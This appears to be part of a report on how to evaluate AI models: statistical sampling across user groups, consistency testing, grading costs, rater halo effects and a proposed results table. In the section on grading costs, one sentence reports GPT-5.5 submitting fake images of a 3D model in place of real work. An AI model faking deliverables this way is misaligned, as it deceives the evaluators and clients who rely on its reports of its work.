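Different users bring different mixes of tasks, and Wu and colleagues ask how many test items an evaluator needs to estimate a model's error for every user. If m groups of users have nothing in common, the number of items must grow at least in proportion to m/ε², where ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimates. The evaluator can then do little better than test for each group separately.

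If the groups overlap, one sample can serve them all. Suppose that 80% of firm A's tasks are emails and 20% are contracts, while firm B has the opposite mix. The evaluator tests equal numbers of each. To estimate firm A's error rate, they multiply the results for emails by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and those for contracts by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If the model fails on 10% of emails and 30% of contracts, the estimate is:

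0.5 × 1.6 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 30% = 14%

Swapping the two weights gives 26% for firm B. This method is called importance weighting. Wu and colleagues prove that it needs a number of items on the order of:

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

Here δ is the acceptable chance that any group's estimate is off by more than ε. V, the χ²-radius, measures how poorly the best shared sample fits the group it fits worst. It is 0 if every group has the same mix, and 0.36 for the two firms. Ignoring the logarithm, the shared sample therefore has to be about 36% larger than a sample for one firm, not twice as large.

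They also prove that this is close to the best possible. Any method that draws from a fixed pool needs at least on the order of V/ε² items, as long as no group concentrates on tasks that are extremely rare in the pool. Some dependence on log m is also unavoidable. The result extends to infinitely many groups if each group is close to one of a limited number of typical mixes of tasks.

The theorems assume that the evaluator knows the whole task family, and Wu and colleagues leave the case of partial knowledge to future work. Partial knowledge is often the harder problem in practice. The Remote Labor Index, for example, has no projects that involve client contact, so weighting its projects can't correct for that omission.

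### Claims that no sample can prove

Some claims cover every task in a family, such as the claim that a model never makes a mistake in addition. Wu and colleagues prove that testing a model from the outside cannot establish such claims in general. Their proof compares a perfect model with one that fails only on a single block of neighbouring inputs, so the two give the same answers until a question lands in that block. If the block contains 2,001 of about a trillion possible inputs (2^40), an evaluator could ask 137 million questions and still have a 75% chance of missing it.

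More generally, suppose that a question consists of n bits and the evaluator can ask T questions. No method can reliably count the model's failures to within M of the true number if:

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2)

This holds even when the model is a fairly small circuit and the evaluator chooses each question in light of earlier answers.

The result is less of a concern for everyday purposes, because the faulty model fails on only about two inputs in a billion and a random sample would correctly show that its average error rate is tiny. The theorem matters when a single rare failure could be disastrous, or when an attacker is looking for one.

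Testing can prove more when the evaluator knows something about how a model can fail. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which check whether an even or odd number of selected bits are 1. Any wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on half of all inputs, so a few random questions will expose it. Nobody knows of a comparable guarantee for language models, whose failures can be confined to narrow questions, such as whether to walk to a car wash.

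### Searching for failures

Because random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures, evaluators also use *adaptive search*, in which each result guides the next test. If a model miscounts the mugs in a photograph, for example, the tester might try more mugs, other objects or a cluttered background. If such clues raise each new test's chance of hitting a weak skill from 5% to 25%, the tester needs 11 tests instead of 59 for a 95% chance of finding one.

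The search can't show how common weak skills are, though. About a quarter of the skills it tests will be weak, and reporting that as the overall rate would overstate it fivefold. Vafa and colleagues' survey had a similar limitation, because they mostly chose pairs of questions they expected to change people's beliefs.

The solution is to draw a separate random sample of tasks, independent of the search. The search then provides a list of failures to fix or avoid, while the random sample shows how often users will meet failures of any kind. Importance weighting could in principle correct the search results instead, but it requires every task to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and a tester who follows hunches cannot supply those probabilities.

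Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam, a test released in November 2026, by searching for simple questions that AI models get wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, started with elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions testing similar skills. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Google has since invited the public to continue the search in a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

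Scores on the exam therefore don't measure success rates on simple questions in general, which are probably higher. The selection may also have been slightly unfair to the five models, since some questions would have been included only because one of those models failed by chance.

### Repeated tries and close variants

The main contribution of Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam is to test whether a model gets a simple question right every time. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change details such as wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

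The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so their failures on the exam came from inconsistency rather than a lack of basic ability.

The drop from about 97% to 86% does not mean that the variants were especially difficult. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of four right answers in a row is:

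0.97^4 = 89%

Most of the drop is to be expected, because small error rates add up. If the same 3% of families had caused all the errors, the consistent score would have stayed near 97%. Errors spread across many families are harder to avoid, because a user who gets a right answer once can't assume the model will answer the same question correctly next time. An automated process with 20 steps, each with a 97% success rate, would finish without an error only 54% of the time.

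The errors did cluster by type of task, with visual perception accounting for 73% of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason also helped much less on visual tasks than on text. A firm that processes scanned receipts should therefore sample images as a separate stratum.

To find where a model stops being reliable, the earlier *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) uses six corrected mathematics benchmarks, from single operations to high school problems, and looks for the hardest one on which the model scores 100%. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 100 questions still allows for an error rate of up to about 3%. The design also risks human projection, since a model with uneven skills can pass a benchmark that people find hard and fail one they find easier.

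### Testing the evaluators

None of these designs shows whether evaluators draw the right conclusions from the results. To find out, an organizer could list many skills, test a model on a random subset, and show evaluators those scores. The evaluators would predict the model's score on each remaining skill, with a 90% interval, and submit their predictions before anyone ran those tests.

Suppose the visible skills correlate at 0.5 with the withheld ones, and a model is 2 standard deviations above average on the visible ones. The evaluator should predict that it will average 1 standard deviation above on the withheld skills, so a prediction of 1.6 is a halo error of 0.6. If ten withheld skills vary independently around the correct prediction, the standard error of their average is about 0.27, which makes an error of 0.6 barely distinguishable from chance. The check therefore needs several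 models, including some that are weak on the visible skills. An evaluator who exaggerates the links between skills will overestimate strong models and underestimate weak ones, while one who is merely optimistic will overestimate both.

The intervals would provide a second measure. If only six of an evaluator's ten 90% intervals contain the true score, the evaluator is probably overconfident, because someone with accurate intervals would get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time.

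Organizers should choose the withheld skills at random. If they picked the most surprising results, even careful evaluators would look bad, much as consultants who trusted GPT-4 did in the brand case. Organizers should also compare the evaluators' predictions with a simple statistical prediction from the same visible scores. Researchers have hidden known scores and predicted them with programs such as BenchPress, but apparently nobody has published the same test with professional evaluators.

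### What these designs cost

Human grading is often the largest expense. Reviews for the automation rate averaged 11.4 minutes each, and three reviewers judged each project, for a total of about 137 hours per model. GDPval used three answers to each of 220 tasks and three graders per answer, or 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour. Comparing several models' work at once would reduce the total, but grading would still be expensive. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes.

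Automatic grading is much cheaper but can fail on new models. On GDPval, an automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. 新智元 reports that on the Remote Labor Index, automatic graders that worked for older models overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model itself. A compromise would be to have people grade a random sample from each stratum and use their grades to correct the automatic scores for the rest.

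Adding a skill usually costs more than adding an item, because someone has to find experts, write instructions and agree on how to mark the answers. For a fixed budget, the number of items per skill that gives the most accurate average is:

√((cost of a new skill / cost of a new item) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If adding a skill takes ten times the resources of adding an item and ρ is 0.3, the best number of items per skill is about five. So even when new skills take far more resources than new items, it is usually better to test many skills with a few items each than a few skills in depth. Large samples are best saved for skills that the decision depends on or that were flagged in an initial round.

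The withheld-skill check would add little work. Developers already run dozens of tests on every new model, so their evaluators would only need to write down their predictions before seeing the results.

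## Can the way results are reported keep readers from overgeneralizing?

Better reporting can help, but people who learn where an AI is weak don't always make better decisions than people who know only its overall accuracy. Experiments so far have tested warnings, lessons and interface changes, but not a full page of results for a language model, so the table later in this section is only a proposal.

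### Telling people how reliable each part is

The obvious remedy is to tell people about each part of a system separately. Rice and Geels tried this in 2010 with a gauge-monitoring task used in other research on trust in automation. As Rice and colleagues describe the design, participants monitored four gauges, each with its own automated aid. Three aids were perfect and one sometimes missed a failure. More information and more feedback each improved performance, but participants still tended to treat the aids as a unit in almost every version of the experiment.

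Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, report the same pattern for four gauges with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Someone who lumps three perfect aids together with one that is 70% reliable will expect the same from each:

(3 × 100% + 70%) / 4 = 92.5%

That is too low for three of the aids and far too high for the fourth.

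Other attempts to get people to judge each part separately also fell short. Lopez and colleagues review an experiment in which feedback on every component stopped people from trusting all of them equally, but one bad component still lowered trust in the good ones. In another, giving four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes made no difference, perhaps because people still saw each one as just another drone.

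### Giving each part its own voice

Lopez and colleagues thought human-like identities might work better, so they gave some of the students in their smart-home experiment a separate voice assistant for each room. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100, once after 12 error-free trials and again after 48 trials in which the living room's automation was only 60% reliable.

| | Living room, before | Living room, after | Other rooms, before | Other rooms, after |
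|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 | 21 | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | 45 | 24 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust in the other rooms hardly changed, as the researchers wanted. With one voice, it rose a lot. The other rooms worked perfectly throughout, so 65 was a more accurate rating than 42. The students with one voice may have learned from 48 more trials that those rooms were reliable, or the faulty room may have made the others look good by comparison. Lopez and colleagues consider the first explanation but favor spillover from the faulty room. Either way, the separate voices kept trust in the rooms separate but did not make it more accurate.

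A developer could copy this design by giving a chatbot's coding and legal advice different names and voices. But users might then ignore the model's record in coding when judging its legal advice, even though the two skills are probably correlated. Human-like identities could also do harm, because Dreyfuss and Raux found that people were less likely to use an AI for everything when it looked like a black box.

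### Adding the weak spots to the headline score

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports the experiment closest to this question. The researchers recruited 225 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had help from an AI and were told it was 90% accurate, and some had the same AI and were told the same figure but were also warned about two of its weak areas. For example, they might be told that the AI was 20% accurate for the type of case they were looking at.

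Each person judged 30 cases. The AI, whose answers the researchers had scripted, was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 in one weak area and 1 of 5 in the other. Its real accuracy was 73%, below the 90% that people had heard.

People with the warnings did significantly better than people without AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate alone. Between the two groups with AI, which is the more relevant comparison, the warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task. They clearly helped in one weak area, telling apart two kinds of woodpecker. People with AI who knew only the headline figure did worse there than people without AI, while those who saw the warning did not. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller benefits.

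The warnings about reviews did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews they covered, which shows how hard such information can be to use. A review is either real or fake, so if an AI is right 20% of the time, people can be right 80% of the time by doing the opposite of what it advises. A warning may need to include instructions on what to do, as well as how often the AI fails.

These warnings also appeared next to the cases they applied to. A buyer who reads about a weakness in a results table has to remember it weeks later and recognize a case it applies to, which is presumably harder. The warnings had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, so a survey of trust would not have shown the benefit for woodpeckers.

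### Teaching people where a model fails

Teaching people about an AI before they use it might solve the problem of remembering. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a program that finds groups of similar cases in which people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in a written rule, and people study the rules before they start, a step called *onboarding*. The researchers tried this with an AI that looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs and with GPT-3.5 answering questions from MMLU. Some people also saw a recommendation on each case about whether to use the AI.

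| Correct answers | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points on traffic lights but did not raise it on the MMLU questions. Everyone who used the AI had already seen a card summarizing how well it and people performed, so the comparison measures what lessons add to that summary. Recommendations did not reliably help in either task.

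*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. Someone who learns that a model gets only 45% of questions right in some subject understands the model better, but should still use its answer if they would get 30% right alone. The researchers therefore repeated the MMLU lessons with 20 people and asked them, before and after, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at recognizing when it would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

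This is encouraging but not strong evidence. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, they saw the same questions both times, and no control group took the test twice without the lessons. The researchers had first tried recruiting online, but even after rewriting the instructions they trusted only two of six responses.

The lessons also caused new mistakes. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. So a warning about one weakness, or praise for one strength, can lead people to overgeneralize.

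Another limit is how many of a model's errors a short list of weaknesses can include. For each group of questions, Stringham and colleagues calculate:

share of errors = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / right answers in the group

The researchers consider a group of questions worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least a third of the questions wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which contained 11.2%. Someone who perfectly learned that one weakness would have had no warning about nearly nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors. Lists of weak subjects may become less useful as models improve, though two models are not enough to establish a trend.

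It is also unclear how long lessons last, or whether people apply them at work. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that evidence for training educators to use AI rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They instead followed 87 educators who took a course and built 214 chatbots, and analysed more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half. As the title indicates, the educators' tests did not match how people then used the chatbots. Experience does not reliably replace lessons either, because people are slow to correct their beliefs about an AI even when they see its results.

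### When less halo means less accuracy

Personnel psychologists have tried to reduce the halo effect by having raters score everyone on one quality before moving on to the next, assigning different qualities to different raters, and training raters to avoid the error. The success of these methods is easy to misjudge, because lower correlations between ratings do not prove that the ratings are more accurate.

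*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) found four measures of halo in use. Researchers looked at how strongly the ratings of different qualities correlated, whether one factor explained most of them, how little one person's ratings varied across those qualities, or whether raters disagreed about particular people. All four measures use only the ratings, without comparing them to how well people performed.

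Suppose that two skills really correlate at .60 but raters' scores correlate at .75. If a new procedure makes raters careless enough that a fifth of the variation in each set of scores is random, the correlation becomes:

.75 × .80 = .60

The excess correlation is gone, but every score is less accurate than before. This kind of problem led Murphy and his colleagues to propose a moratorium.

In 1980 the psychologists John Bernardin and Earl Pence found that raters trained to avoid halo and leniency showed less of both but rated less accurately. *Frame-of-reference training*, which uses examples to teach raters what good and poor work looks like on each quality, has a better record on accuracy.

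The case for rating one quality at a time is more indirect. Saal and colleagues cite a 1949 finding that ratings correlated more when the traits were closer together on the form. Separating the traits should therefore lower the correlations, but that wouldn't show that the scores are more accurate. Using a different rater for each quality prevents a rater's score on one quality from influencing their score on another, while preserving any real correlation between the qualities (true halo). However, if one rater is stricter than the rest, the quality they rate will look like a weakness.

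In 1922 Harold Rugg concluded that averaging several raters made ratings more accurate, but he judged accuracy mainly by how well the raters agreed. Averaging cancels out errors that differ between raters but doesn't remove an impression they all share, such as the belief that a famous model must be good at everything.

For AI evaluations, these results suggest using separate graders for each skill, none of whom know the model's name or its other scores. All the graders would also mark a shared set of answers, to check whether some grade more strictly than others. This would protect the scores from halo error, but readers could still let a model's score on one skill influence their judgment of its other skills.

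### A proposed result table

Saal and colleagues describe two forms of the halo effect. In the weak form, a general impression affects judgments only where information is missing or ambiguous. In the strong form, it changes judgments even when people have enough information to judge each quality separately. Reporting a score for each skill should help with the weak form by giving readers the missing information. Readers may still guess about skills the table leaves out, so it should list important untested skills too.

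Here is a proposed page of results, with invented numbers for a model that an accounting firm might buy. The "weakest stratum" is the group of similar tasks on which the model scored lowest.

| Skill | Items | Score (95% interval) | Weakest stratum (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording invoices | 120 | 90% (83–94%) | Scanned receipts, 21 of 30: 70% (52–83%) |
| Matching payments to accounts | 60 | 95% (86–98%) | Foreign currency, 12 of 15: 80% (55–93%) |
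| Answering clients' emails | 60 | 70% (57–80%) | Vague requests, 6 of 20: 30% (15–52%) |
| Giving tax advice | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Spotting fraud | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The headline score would be 207 out of 240, or 86%. Readers couldn't tell from it that the model fails most vague requests, or that nobody has checked its tax advice. If the evaluator has a statistical prediction for an untested skill, the table could include it, labelled as a prediction and with its own interval.

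The last column needs care, because the lowest of many scores is often low partly by chance. If a model's true success rate is 90% in each of ten strata and the evaluator tests 20 items in each, there is a 76% chance that at least one stratum will score 80% or less. The evaluator should retest the weakest stratum with new items before calling it a weakness. The strata should also be groups that users can recognize, such as scanned receipts, since Stringham and colleagues' participants had trouble matching questions to descriptions.

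It is an open question whether the table would change what readers believe. Researchers could test this by showing some readers the headline score and others the table, then asking both groups to predict the model's scores on skills that neither covers.

### Readers who want one number

The main objection to detailed reporting is that readers and buyers want one number. A buyer comparing 20 models will not study 20 tables, and a manager has to choose one model. A single score is also informative, because one general factor explains much of the variation in benchmark scores. Extra information about a model can also make people worse at noticing its errors, according to research cited by Cabrera and colleagues, who kept their own warnings short and few for that reason.

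These are good reasons to publish an overall score, which may be all a buyer needs to draw up a shortlist, but they are weaker reasons to publish it alone. The woodpecker result shows that people who know only a high overall score can do worse than people without AI, and reporting the weakest stratum would add only a line.

The buyer's own number may also differ from the published one. Suppose that tax advice makes up 20% of the accounting firm's work and that the model would get 86% of the rest right. Its success rate across all of the work could then be anywhere between these limits:

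lowest: 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 0% = 69%

highest: 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 100% = 89%

The firm could narrow this range with a prediction based on the model's other skills, but that prediction would have its own margin of error. A developer who had to advertise "69% to 89%" instead of "86%" would have a reason to test the model on tax advice.
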